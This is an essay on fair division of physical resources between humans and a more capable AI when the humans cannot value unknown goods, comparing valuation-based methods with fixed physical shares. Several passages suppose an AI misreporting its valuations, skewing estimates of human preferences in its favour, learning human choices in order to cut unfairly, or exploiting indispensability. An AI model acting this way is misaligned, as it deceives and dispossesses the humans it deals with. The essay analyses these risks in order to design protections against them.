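# Fixed shares of physical resources for humans who cannot value what is being divided with AI

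## What goes wrong when one party cannot say what the goods are worth?

Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists study fair division, which is the problem of how to split resources among parties who each have a claim on them. Typical cases are heirs dividing an estate, a divorcing couple dividing a house and a pension, and two states with a disputed border. Almost every method starts with a *valuation* from each party, a statement, usually in numbers, of how much each good is worth to it. Valuations have to come from the parties themselves, because the market price of a couple's summer cottage doesn't show how much each of them wants it.

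Humans may one day have to divide matter, energy or territory with artificial minds far more capable than they are. Asking each party what the goods are worth may not work then, because some could be *unknown goods*, whose important uses the humans have not conceived and so cannot assign probabilities to. The humans can still write down a number, and the standard division methods will run on it as on any other.

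*Information Theoretic Cutting of a Cake* (Delgosha and Gohari, 2012) sets out the usual tests of a division. A division is *proportional* if each of n equally entitled parties receives at least 1/n of the total value by its own valuation, and *envy-free* if no party would prefer another's bundle. It is *Pareto efficient* if no other division would make one party better off without making another worse off, and *equitable* if all parties receive the same value, each by its own valuation. Some of these tests are weak alone, since giving everything to one party is Pareto efficient and throwing everything away is equitable. With two parties and values that add up across goods, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent, because a party that holds at least half by its own valuation cannot prefer the other share.

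The oldest method is *divide and choose*, in which one party cuts the goods into two parts and the other takes the part it prefers. Delgosha and Gohari trace it to the story of Abram and Lot dividing the land in the Hebrew Bible. A cutter who knows nothing of the other's tastes should make two parts that it values equally, which secures it exactly half. The chooser often gets more than half. The method assumes that both parties can tell what the parts are worth.

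### The adjusted winner procedure

Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, designed a more refined method for two parties, called adjusted winner. Each party secretly spreads 100 points over the goods, and a mediator gives each good to whichever party put more points on it. Usually one party, the leader, now holds more of its own points than the other does, so the mediator moves goods, or fractions of goods, from the leader to the other party until the totals match. The mediator starts with the leader's good that has the smallest ratio of the leader's points to the other party's points, because the leader then gives up the least for each point the other party gains.

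NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website based on Brams and Taylor's two books, uses a divorce as an example. Bob gets the home, which he rates at 30 points and Carol at 20, along with some minor items that he rates at 10. Carol gets the retirement account (50 points to Bob's 40) and the summer cottage (15 to his 10). Both rate the investments at 10, and these go to Bob because he is behind. Carol now has 65 points and Bob has 50, so she must transfer something to him to even the totals. The retirement account moves first because the ratio of her points to his is lower for the account (1.25) than for the cottage (1.5). Moving all of it would put Bob ahead, so he receives only a fraction p. The totals match when 50 + 40p = 15 + 50(1 − p), which gives p = 1/6, and each of them ends with about 56.7 points.

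In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) proved that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is Pareto efficient and equitable and splits at most one good. Its divisions are also envy-free, and therefore proportional. Advocates have recommended it for border conflicts, water disputes and divorces. But Aziz and colleagues stress that all these properties hold for the valuations the parties declare, which may differ from their true ones.

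Most discussion of that gap concerns lying. Suppose Carol values a Matisse at 75 points and a Picasso at 25, and Bob values them the other way round. If both report honestly, each gets 75 points. But if Carol knows Bob's numbers and he does not know hers, she can report 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso. She then keeps the whole Matisse, appears to have only 26 points, and receives a third of the Picasso in compensation. Her true score rises to 83.3 and Bob's drops to 50. Adjusted winner is therefore not *strategy-proof*, meaning that a party can gain by misreporting its valuation. Bob cannot get less than 50, though, because an honest party is guaranteed at least half by its own valuation. NYU considers the remaining risk minor because so few people know the other side's points exactly, but an AI that has studied the humans it is negotiating with might well know them.

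### A division that looks fair and is not

Honesty guarantees Bob half of the points he wrote down, but that half is worth having only if he assigned the points correctly. In an example with two goods, A is land of a familiar kind and B is an unknown good. We assume each good is *homogeneous*, meaning that equal amounts of it are interchangeable.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans report | 90 | 10 |
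| AI reports | 20 | 80 |
| Humans' values once they learn what B is for | 10 | 90 |

The mediator gives A to the humans and B to the AI. The humans then have 90 of their points and the AI has 80 of its own, so the humans must give up some of A to make the scores equal. If they keep a fraction p of A, the scores are equal when 90p = 80 + 20(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11. The humans keep 10/11 of A, the AI gets B and the remaining 1/11 of A, and both sides score about 81.8. Both sides have told the truth as they understood it, and the division passes all the tests.

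Then the humans discover what B can do, and their values turn out to be 10 for A and 90 for B. Their 10/11 of A is now worth about 9.1 points to them, and the AI's bundle is worth about 90.9 by the same values.

If the humans had known what the goods were worth to them and reported 10 for A and 90 for B from the start, they would have won B outright and handed part of it back. By the same arithmetic, they would have kept 10/17 of B, and each side would have received about 52.9 points. Their ignorance therefore loses them about 44 points and gains the AI about 29. The AI can gain this way without deceiving anyone, but the gain still bears on whether the humans can rely on it to tell them about B.

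A dishonest AI that knew the humans' report could do even better by announcing 89 points for A and 11 for B. The humans would then keep only about 56 percent of A. That share is worth 50.3 points by their report, just above the guaranteed half, but 5.6 points by their true values.

Divide and choose has the same weakness. If the humans cut, they put 5/9 of A in one part and the remaining 4/9 with all of B in the other, because those parts look equal to them. The AI takes the part with B, and the humans are left with 5.6 true points again. The humans do better as choosers, at least against an AI that cuts by its own valuation. It would put A and 3/8 of B in one part and 5/8 of B in the other. The humans would take the part with A, which is worth about 44 true points to them. An AI that knew how the humans valued the goods would cut differently and leave them with close to 5.6 points.

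### Noisy estimates, known risks and unawareness

Being wrong about a good can mean several things, and for some of them fair-division theory has good answers.

The mildest case is a noisy estimate. The party knows what the goods are for and gets the numbers somewhat wrong. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, asked how much envy such errors can cause when m indivisible items go to n parties. They assume that each item is truly worth between 0 and b to each party, and that no report is off by more than ε. The method they analyse is Round-Robin, in which the parties take turns and each picks the remaining item to which it has given the highest number. They prove that no party will then envy another by more than

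2ε⌈m/n⌉ + b,

where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up. By the reported numbers, Round-Robin never leaves a party envying another by more than the value of one item. No bundle holds more than ⌈m/n⌉ items, so a party can have overrated its own bundle by at most ε⌈m/n⌉ and underrated the other's by the same amount. The single leftover item adds at most b. With two parties, a hundred items worth up to 1 each and errors of at most 0.05, the envy cannot exceed 6, in a division where fifty middling items are worth about 25.

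A cleverer rule cannot do much better. Dang and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can guarantee envy below 2εm/n, which is 5 in the same case. Suppose every reported value is one half. However the rule divides the items, a party's own items may each turn out to be worth ε less than reported, and its neighbour's ε more.

The results are better when the values are random rather than chosen by an adversary. If every true value is drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and every error independently from another, then giving each item to whoever reports the highest value produces an envy-free division with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of items grows. This holds however large the errors are, because a high report is still some evidence of a high value. But when the humans are unaware of some of B's uses, their low figure for B is no evidence that it is worth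 little to them, because they would have reported much the same figure whatever those uses were.

When the risk is known, the party can list the possible outcomes and their odds, and fairness then has two meanings. One can judge a division *ex ante*, before anyone learns what the goods are worth or draws a lottery, or *ex post*, afterwards. Tossing a coin for the entire estate is envy-free ex ante, as the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) observes, but the loser will envy the winner afterwards. Economists have worked on the tension between the two since Diamond published a paradox about it in 1967, and *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) credits Myerson with bringing the subject into fair division in 1981.

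*Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) gives an example with two fishers, Tina, who wants only tuna, and Sam, who wants only salmon. Two known fishing grounds each yield 5 tons of both fish. A third is unexplored, and for each species independently it holds 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. If Tina gets the two known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons of the fish they want, so the division is envy-free ex ante (before the third ground is explored). It is envy-free ex post (once the yields are known) with probability only 0.0099, because Sam nearly always ends up with nothing. If each gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina will object beforehand, but there is a 0.99 probability that neither will envy the other afterwards.

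Igarashi and Oh also identify conditions under which the division that is fair ex ante is the most likely to be fair ex post. One is that the catches at each ground follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, with the same average for both fish. That likelihood can still be low. For two parties whose luck is independent, and with ties rare, Igarashi and Oh's formula gives only about a one in four chance that neither envies the other afterwards. So even people who know the odds perfectly should expect some regret. But they can calculate how much, because the odds can be specified, as in "1,000 tons with probability 0.01".

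Nobody can say what a good is worth if they have no conception of it. The economist Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines this condition as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Schipper places it beyond risk, where a person knows the possibilities and their odds, and beyond ambiguity, where the person knows the possibilities but struggles to give them odds. An unaware person does not have the possibilities in mind at all. One of Schipper's examples is the antibiotic properties of *Penicillium* mould. Before anyone had the idea of an antibiotic, nobody could have wondered whether the mould was one.

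The difference is one of kind, as a short proof by Dekel and co-authors, which Schipper reproduces, shows. The standard model of ignorance lists possible states of the world and specifies which of them a person can tell apart. The proof adds some modest requirements. A person who is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it. She never knows of a specific thing that she is unaware of it. If she is unaware of a thing, she is also unaware of her unawareness. And she knows whatever is true in every state on the list. Suppose she is unaware of some use of B. She is then unaware of her unawareness, so she does not know that she fails to know about it. Yet she fails to know about it in every state, so she must know that she does. The requirements therefore contradict each other unless she is aware of everything. Ex ante fairness needs the list of states,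 so it does not apply directly to a party that cannot write the list.

A party that cannot say what the goods are worth may still be content with the terms. In Schipper's example, a firm's shares are priced at $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120, so both consider $100 at least fair. The humans who scored 81.8 points for most of A were satisfied in the same way, and their satisfaction was no evidence about B.

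Suppose A is still worth 90 units to the humans, but B turns out to be worth V units instead of 10. Under adjusted winner they hold 10/11 of A, worth 81.8 units, while the AI holds B and 1/11 of A, worth V + 8.2. Their envy is the difference, V − 73.6, and it has no upper limit because nothing the humans know limits V. In the running example V is 810, or 81 times the figure they reported. Rescaling the total to 100 points does cap the envy at 100, but only because all the goods together are then worth 100. As V grows, the humans' share of the total value shrinks towards zero.

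Dang and colleagues' formula does not help here. It holds for any ε, even an unknown one, but in the running example each report is off by 80 points. With two goods, two parties and a cap of 100 points, the formula's bound on envy is 2 × 80 + 100 = 260, which is more than the total number of points. The humans also could not have supplied the figure of 80 beforehand. Dang and colleagues study a variant in which each item's true value is revealed as soon as someone receives it, but their bound on envy there also grows with ε.

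The humans can partly protect themselves by hedging. Even if they cannot name any further uses for B, they can know that some may exist and raise their figure for it. Suppose they split their points 50–50. Adjusted winner then gives them all of A and 3/13 of B, a share they will later value at about 31 points. That is much better than 9.1 but still far short of half. To hedge by the right amount, they would need to know how much the uses they have not thought of are worth.

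### Letting an AI estimate what informed humans would want

If the humans cannot value B, perhaps the AI can do it for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists informed preferences among the things an AI might aim at, meaning what a person would want it to do "if I were rational and informed". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier based a proposal on this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his request but does not help him. What he really wants is the box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should likewise act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together.

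In the running example, the remedy works perfectly in theory. The AI replaces the humans' 90 and 10 with its own estimate of 10 and 90, and the humans receive 10/17 of B. If the estimate were right, no division by physical measure could be more efficient, so this remedy is the strongest alternative to physical shares.

The humans could not tell whether the estimate was right. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium distance if agreement would take extended education and argument, and long distance if the person would find the result "blankly incomprehensible". Fred and the diamond are a short-distance case, and Fred can check by opening the box. If the AI can explain B's uses to the humans, they can fill in their own points without an estimate. They need the estimate only where explanation fails, and there they cannot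 check it. Yudkowsky wanted much higher standards of predictability for an extrapolation used to direct people to do some positive thing they cannot comprehend than for one used to warn them against something. Among humans, he thought, a helper should not go beyond the point where a friend would readily agree.

The AI that estimates what the goods are worth to the humans may also be claiming a share of them. It would get 29 fewer points by entering 10 and 90 for the humans than by leaving their mistake alone, and the humans could not tell an honest estimate from one skewed in the AI's favor. A separate AI with no stake in the outcome would remove the conflict of interest, but the humans would still have to trust its answer. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, Yudkowsky reserves it for builders who are extremely confident that they can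 align an AI on complicated targets. *Position* (2026) objects that the approach requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation, and contrasts its output with qualities such as accuracy and competence, which people can check against the outside world today.

Some evidence shows how accurate such estimates are when people can check them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's answers about their workplace preferences with those of "digital twins", language-model stand-ins for the same people. The average answers differed by a statistically significant margin on seven of eight preferences. The twins mostly overstated what people wanted, including on sustainability and collaboration, but understated their interest in career development. Models have improved a great deal since, and a newer one might well close the gap. But the researchers found the gap by asking people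 who knew what they wanted from their jobs. The same check isn't possible for B, because no humans already understand it.

There may be no single right answer to estimate. *On the limits of idealized values* counts indeterminacy among the problems with defining what a person should value as what an idealized version of that person would value. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that different possible futures of Fred, each well educated, would not reach identical conclusions. If one well-informed version of humanity would put 90 points on B and another 40, an honest estimator still has to choose between them, and the choice decides who gets most of B.

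### Dividing by physical measure

The alternative is to divide the goods without asking what they are worth. A *physical share* is a claim to a stated fraction of a resource measured in physical units such as mass, energy, area or volume. In the running example, the humans would take half of A and half of B. Because the division would not depend on reported points, the humans could not lose by reporting the wrong ones, and the AI could not gain by misreporting its own or guessing theirs. The humans would own half of B even before they knew why they should want it. For homogeneous goods whose values add up, equal shares of everything guarantee the humans half the total value under whatever valuation they later come to hold, but give up the gains from letting each side have more of what it values most.

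## What does a physical share guarantee without anyone's valuation?

Suppose n parties have equal claims to some homogeneous goods, and each takes 1/n of every good. The n bundles are then identical, so no party can prefer another's bundle to its own, which makes the division envy-free. This result doesn't depend on what the parties know, so it holds even if a party values the goods wrongly, can't value them, or learns a century later what one of them is for.

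Theorists usually mention the result in passing. *Fair Division with Allocator's Preference* (2023) calls the equal split trivial, and Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022) note it in *Beyond Cake Cutting* before turning to the harder problem of finding an envy-free division that wastes less. The equal split is also strategy-proof, as *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024) points out.

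The proof assumes that each party cares only about its own bundle, so it doesn't cover humans who object to what the AI does with its half. It also assumes equal shares. If the humans get a tenth of everything and the AI gets the rest, the humans may well envy the AI, and their protection then depends on how much of the total value their tenth contains.

### From a fraction of the goods to a fraction of the value

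Suppose there are Q₁ units of one good, Q₂ of another and so on, and that a unit of each is worth w₁, w₂ and so on to the humans. Everything together is worth

W = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …

With a fraction f of each good, the humans hold

w₁fQ₁ + w₂fQ₂ + … = f(w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …) = fW.

f factors out whatever the w's are, so the humans can settle on f before they know any of the w's. If B in the running example turns out to be worth 810 units and A is still worth 90, half of each good gives the humans 450 of the 900 units, whereas adjusted winner left them with 81.8.

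The calculation assumes that values add up across goods and that half as much of a good is worth half as much, but neither has to be exactly true. If a machine needs a ton of A and a ton of B, each good is useless without the other, but half of each still builds half as many machines. Diminishing returns help the humans. Caragiannis and colleagues mention a party that can use only so much energy in a day. If the supply is 100 units and the party can use 60, half the supply gives it 50, which is five sixths of what it could use.

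The guarantee fails when returns rise with quantity. Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of shares in a company, which may become far more valuable to a holder who passes one half and gains control. If two parties hold half each, neither has control, and each half may be worth much less to its holder than half the value of the whole company. The division is then envy-free but not proportional. A project that needs 60 of 100 units of energy is a harsher case, because half the supply cannot complete it. With economies of scale the loss is more gradual, but it is worse for small shares. If value grows with the square of the quantity, half of a good is worth a quarter as much as the whole, and a tenth is worth a hundredth as much.

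The humans can't rule out beforehand that half of B will be useless, because they don't know whether B has a threshold. If both halves are useless, the humans and the AI could pool them or take turns using the whole, but the humans would then be relying on an agreement with the AI as well as on their share.

The sum also covers only the goods that the parties list. Suppose A and B are worth 100 units together, and a third good that nobody listed is worth 900. If the AI takes the third good, the humans' half of everything on the list is worth 50 units out of 1,000. Equal splitting protects humans who don't know what a listed good is for, but not if they don't know that a good exists.

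### Goods that differ from place to place

Half the area of a territory may not hold half its value. Suppose the parties fix a border without asking what the land is worth, and the humans take the western half. If everything valuable turns out to be in the east, they get nothing of value. The same could happen with any other border, so no fixed division of a heterogeneous good guarantees the humans any of its value under every valuation they might later form.

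They could do better if they could list the possibilities. *Truthful Fair Division* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2010) describes an old puzzle called the problem of the Nile. Each year the river floods, watering some of a village's land and perhaps ruining some, so the worth of each plot depends on how high the water rises. The statistician Jerzy Neyman proved that if the number of possible heights is finite, the land can be divided among k residents so that each has land worth 1/k of the total at every height. The villagers need a list of the possible heights, but not how likely each one is. Nobody can write the corresponding list for an unknown good. Neyman's proof also gives no method for finding the division.

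### Drawing lots

Drawing lots needs no list. If land is cut into k pieces in any way and each of k parties gets one at random, Mossel and Tamuz show that each party can expect 1/k of the value. Each party has a 1/k chance of getting each piece, so its expected value is 1/k of the sum of the pieces' values, which is 1/k of the whole. The proof assumes that values add up across pieces, but nobody has to know them, so the result also holds for a valuation that the humans form later. For goods that arrive one at a time, *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that giving each new good to a random recipient is both proportional and envy-free ex ante.

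An expected half gives the humans little protection when a single draw decides everything they will ever own, because they could end up with nothing. *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (2026) calls it needlessly unfair to allocate 101 items by a single draw when each party could take 50 and toss a coin for the last.

No lottery can remove the risk completely. If every possible outcome of a draw were fair under every valuation, the parties could pick any one of them and skip the draw. But every fixed border is unfair under some valuation, so a draw between the two sides of a border always leaves some chance of a bad result. *Randomized Online Fair Division* similarly proves that, for goods that arrive one by one, randomness does not improve a guarantee that has to hold in every outcome.

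### Cutting finely

Dividing a resource into more, smaller pieces makes a bad result less likely, provided the value is spread out. Suppose land worth 100 points consists of 10,000 equally valuable parcels, and a separate coin toss decides who gets each one. On average, the humans get 50 points, with a standard deviation of half a point. *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (2016) proves something similar for m items whose values to a party are independent draws from one distribution. If each item goes to one of n parties at random, then for any fixed ρ below 1, such as 0.99, the chance that some party gets less than ρ/n of the total value shrinks at least as fast as n²/m.

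When value changes gradually from place to place, alternating strips works better. If 100 strips of land are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units, a party that gets every odd-numbered strip holds 2,500 of the 5,050 units, or 49.5 percent. A single coin toss to decide who gets the odd strips makes each party's expected share exactly half. The toss also protects the humans if the AI has surveyed the land and drawn the strips so that the valuable ones all have even numbers.

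Neither method works when the value sits in one spot. If the only valuable thing in the territory is a single spring, whoever gets that parcel gets everything, even if there are a million others. Mossel and Tamuz cite a bound on the envy that random assignment is likely to cause, which grows in proportion to

α√(m ln k),

where α is the value of the most valuable item, m the number of items and k the number of parties. For two parties and the 10,000 equal parcels, α is 0.01 and the formula gives about 0.8 points, up to a constant factor. If one parcel holds nearly all the value, α is close to 100 and the formula gives more than 8,000 points, which tells the parties nothing about land worth 100.

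Dividing a resource into smaller parcels helps even out the value of shares only if the cuts go through the valuable part and leave the pieces usable. This is easier with an ore body than with a harbor. Small parcels may also rule out uses that need a large unbroken area, so making shares more equal in value can leave more of them below the minimum size for those uses.

### Whole sites with uncertain yields

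Because Igarashi and Oh's two fishers, Tina and Sam, divided whole fishing grounds, they had to choose between a division that was fair in advance and one that was likely to be fair afterwards. They could avoid this choice by each taking half the catch from every ground. Each would still expect 10 tons of the fish they want, and neither would envy the other whatever the unexplored ground held. Drawing a line through the middle of the unexplored ground might not avoid the choice, because the fish could all be on one side.

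Sometimes the sites have to stay whole. With the Poisson catches, the division that is fair ex ante is then also the most likely to be fair ex post. Igarashi and Oh prove the same for two parties under broader conditions. Each site's value must follow the same distribution for both parties, all the draws must be independent, and each value must behave like a sum of independent draws from one basic distribution. The last condition would hold if every site consisted of standard plots, with more plots in some sites than in others. A division is then fair ex ante when both parties have the same number of plots.

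Both parties are most likely to be content when they get equal numbers of plots. This is easiest to see when ties never happen. Let p be the probability that the humans' plots turn out to be worth at least as much to them as the AI's plots. Because the two parties' values follow the same distribution, the probability that the AI is content with its plots is 1 − p. The probability that both are content is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, as it is when the numbers of plots are equal.

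This is an argument for physical shares of unexplored territory, since the parties can count plots without knowing anything about the distribution. But the plots must in fact be alike and independent. With three or more parties, Igarashi and Oh need a further condition, such as a continuous basic distribution, to rule out odd exceptions. In one they describe, dividing 3,000 plots into shares of 998, 1,001 and 1,001 is slightly more likely to leave all three parties content than giving them 1,000 each.

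Even with equal counts, the chance that a division between two parties is fair ex post is still only one in four, and it can be lower when their distributions differ. If the distributions are all log-concave, a broad class of single-peaked shapes that includes the bell curve, Igarashi and Oh show that a division that is fair ex ante is also fair ex post with probability at least e⁻², or about 14 percent.

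The results also change if the humans and the AI end up valuing each site identically. Igarashi and Oh's example is a hundred one-dollar bills and a lottery ticket that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01. If one person takes the bills and the other takes the ticket, each has an expected value of $100, but one is certain to envy the other after the draw. If they split the bills evenly and one also keeps the ticket, there will be no envy with probability 0.99. If they split both the bills and whatever the ticket pays evenly, there will be no envy at all. When such common values vary continuously, no division of whole items has any chance of being exactly equal.

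### Letting the humans choose later

The humans might instead delay choosing until they know more. In divide and choose, the cutter never needs the chooser's valuation. *How to Share a Cake with a Secret Agent* (Chèze, 2018) extends this to any number of parties. All but one cut the goods into one piece per party. The remaining party, the "secret agent", answers no questions and then takes any piece. Whichever piece it takes, the others can share out the rest so that everyone has at least an equal share by their own valuation.

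Suppose the method is used to divide a strip of land among two AIs, P and Q, and the humans, who are the secret agent. P and Q each mark the point where the land to the left is worth a third of the total to them, and they cut at whichever mark is further left, say P's. The left piece is then worth exactly a third to P and at most a third to Q. Q cuts the rest into two parts that it values equally, so each is worth at least a third of the total to it. The humans then pick a piece. If they take one of Q's two parts, Q takes the other and P takes the left piece. If they take the left piece, P chooses between Q's two parts, which are together worth two thirds to P, so the better one is worth at least a third. Q gets the other part. The humans also get at least a third, because the best of three pieces cannot be worth less.

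The others can cut the land now and the humans can pick a piece much later. If the humans know the land's uses by then, they get at least an equal share by their informed valuation, even if they had never heard of those uses when the others cut. Each piece is also an unbroken stretch of land, which matters if the uses turn out to need space. Deep-seabed mining rules include a related arrangement, in which an applicant offers two sites and an international authority keeps one.

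But while the humans wait to choose, P cannot know which piece it will own, so nobody can safely build on any of the land. If the AIs use all of it anyway, the humans will be choosing among different pieces from the ones the AIs cut.

The method also allows only one secret agent. Chèze's counterexample has two, who both turn out to value only the same piece. Whoever picks second gets a piece they consider worthless, and the parties who made the cuts could not have foreseen it. So humanity would have to choose as a single party and then divide its piece internally. The theorem would not cover several nations that each wanted to wait and choose by their own later values.

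Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi (2018), in *Fair Division with a Secretive Agent*, extend the idea to envy-freeness, which they achieve approximately for divisible goods. The agent who picks first can always take its favorite bundle and so envies nobody, whatever its valuation. It may still do badly if it doesn't value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Suppose an AI and a group of humans are dividing two left gloves and two right gloves. The AI values each glove equally, and the humans value only matching pairs. The AI can put both left gloves in one bundle and both right gloves in the other, which is a fair cut by its own valuation. The humans envy nobody, since both bundles are worthless to them, but they would have got a pair if they had made the cut.

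### Why a predictable chooser loses and a coin toss helps

Choosing later works only if the humans know what they want by then. If they still do not, a cutter that can predict their choice can exploit it.

A cutter who knows the chooser's valuation gains even when the chooser is well informed. Brânzei and Phillips (2026) show in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* that she can offer a piece worth exactly half to the chooser and keep the rest. In one of their examples, the piece she keeps is worth five eighths of the cake to her. She can gain more with more cuts. If she likes the two ends of the cake and he likes the middle, one cut forces her to give up an end, but two cuts let her offer him the middle and keep both ends. The chooser still gets half by his own valuation, but if he is mistaken about the goods, that half may be worth much less, which is how the humans in the running example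 could end up with 5.6 points out of 100.

The cutter can also learn the other player's valuation by watching what they choose. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies two players, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly divide identical cakes. Alice cuts, and Bob always takes the piece he prefers. From each choice, she learns which side of the cut contains his midpoint, the point that divides the cake into two pieces he values equally, so she can search for it by repeated halving. After ten cakes she has narrowed it down to about a thousandth of the original range, and from then on she cuts next to it and takes nearly all the gains.

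In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018), subjects in one two-person procedure earned an average of 77 points when they did not know their opponent's preferences and 87 when they did. Most of the benefit came from trying out cuts against the same opponent. An AI with long records of human choices might not need this practice.

Bob can protect himself by tossing a coin to commit to left or right before he sees the cut. Alice can't predict his choice, and because he gets each piece half the time, he receives half the cake's value on average, wherever she cuts. Alternating between left and right does not work, because Alice knows which side he will take next and can leave almost nothing there. Brânzei and colleagues also give Bob a more refined rule without randomness. He divides the cake into many intervals that he values equally, then alternates between left and right separately for the cuts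 that fall in each interval. But he has to know his own valuation to find those intervals, which the coin toss does not require.

With a coin toss, as with any drawing of lots, the humans may get the worse piece. The AI's own caution can reduce this risk. If the AI cuts unevenly, it may get the worse piece itself, so an AI that dislikes risk will cut the goods into two parts that it values equally. Its cut reflects what it knows about the goods' uses. In the running example, this cut leaves the humans with either 44 or 56 of their true points.

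Mossel and Tamuz turn this into a formal rule. Each party reports a valuation, a mediator finds pieces that are equal according to every report, and a random draw assigns them. No party can raise its expected value by lying, and an honest party that knows its own values faces no risk. A party whose report is wrong still gets an equal share in expectation. The protection is weaker if the AI's returns rise with quantity. Caragiannis and colleagues observe that such a party would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a certain half, so it might make one piece valuable and the other worthless.

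### Uses that no contract lists

Instead of a share, the AI could offer the humans a list of benefits, such as a fixed amount of food, housing and medical care each year. Economists have studied a similar choice between owning an asset and having a contract for its services. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide everything else about an asset. They virtually define ownership as holding the residual rights.

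In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book, and the contract does not mention a further print run. The publisher then learns that another run would be profitable. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether that run happens and can ask for a share of the profit.

Hart's revised Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives a longer example. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a contract for many years of coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to specify. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant has no other source nearby, so the mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered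 the cleaner coal itself. The parties could have settled in advance who would decide about such a problem, even though they could not have named it.

A physical share covers uses that nobody had thought of when the agreement was made, which no list of promised benefits can do, however generous it is. Under such a list, the gain from a newly discovered use of B goes to whoever owns B, because the list does not mention that use. If the humans own half of B, the new use of that half belongs to them, and they can put it into practice, refuse it or ask to be paid for it.

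The theory's assumptions fit two firms better than they fit humans and a far more capable AI. Hart notes that in the formal models, including those he developed with the economist John Moore, both parties can see what the contract left out by the time they renegotiate. But the humans may own the right to decide about a new use of B without knowing that the use exists.

Hart also points out that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for producing the cleaner coal. If only one AI can put B to work, it could make similar demands of the humans who own half of it. They could bargain much better if they could learn to use B themselves or choose among competing AIs. The AI may also put less effort into finding uses for the humans' half, just as a mine manager has less reason to look for improvements after losing control to an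 owner who can veto them or take part of the gain.

Residual rights cover unlisted uses of an asset the humans own, but not assets missing from the agreement. Owning half of A and half of B therefore gives the humans no say over the third good, worth 900 units. They would need an agreement that covers whole categories, such as one that gives them half of all the matter in a region, so that it includes goods nobody has named.

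## Which resources would be divided, and in what unit?

An agreement can give humans half of all the matter in a region without listing goods, but it must still specify which region it covers, who counts as a party, and what "half" means. Writers who have made proposals for the period after superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything) settle these points differently.

### Claims to space in *AI 2040*

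One proposal comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The six authors call this course Plan A and describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance, which the authors class as speculative analysis, cover what happens next.

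In the AI 2040 scenario, people receive claims to resources in space, which they can trade for assets on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay critical of the epilogue, reports that other options were considered, including making people wait before selling and releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. Another suggestion is that a tenth might go to people who behaved altruistically. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario includes an auction to determine who gets how many galaxies.

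Only the first step of this design works without valuations. A person can own a claim to a share of the sky without any idea what it is worth, but needs some estimate of its value to bid for more or to sell. The parties are also all human. By 2040 the scenario's superintelligences reliably do what people intend, and help human governments with the division instead of competing for a share. This problem is therefore easier than the one in the running example, where the party that understands B also wants it.

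Nobody yet has the authority to hand out such claims. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) notes that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits national sovereignty claims on other planets, but the proclamation asserts that Americans may settle the solar system under US law. *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, the news might take millions of years to reach nearby galaxies.

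### Shares of computing capacity

In the Plan A scenario, the US government pays every American adult a "citizen's dividend" as AIs take over more of the work. The money comes from permit fees on computing power and robots. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, most of the fees go to this dividend, which starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. Astral Codex Ten instead gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Adults outside the US and China get an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035.

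Most goods other than computing power become so cheap in the scenario that ordinary prices are a poor guide to what a payment is worth. The dividend is therefore pegged to computing power and rises as the economy produces more of it. Recipients hold something close to a share of computing capacity, paid in money. But the peg reflects a judgment that computing power will be the good that stays scarce. If another good turned out to matter more, the dividend would give recipients no claim to it.

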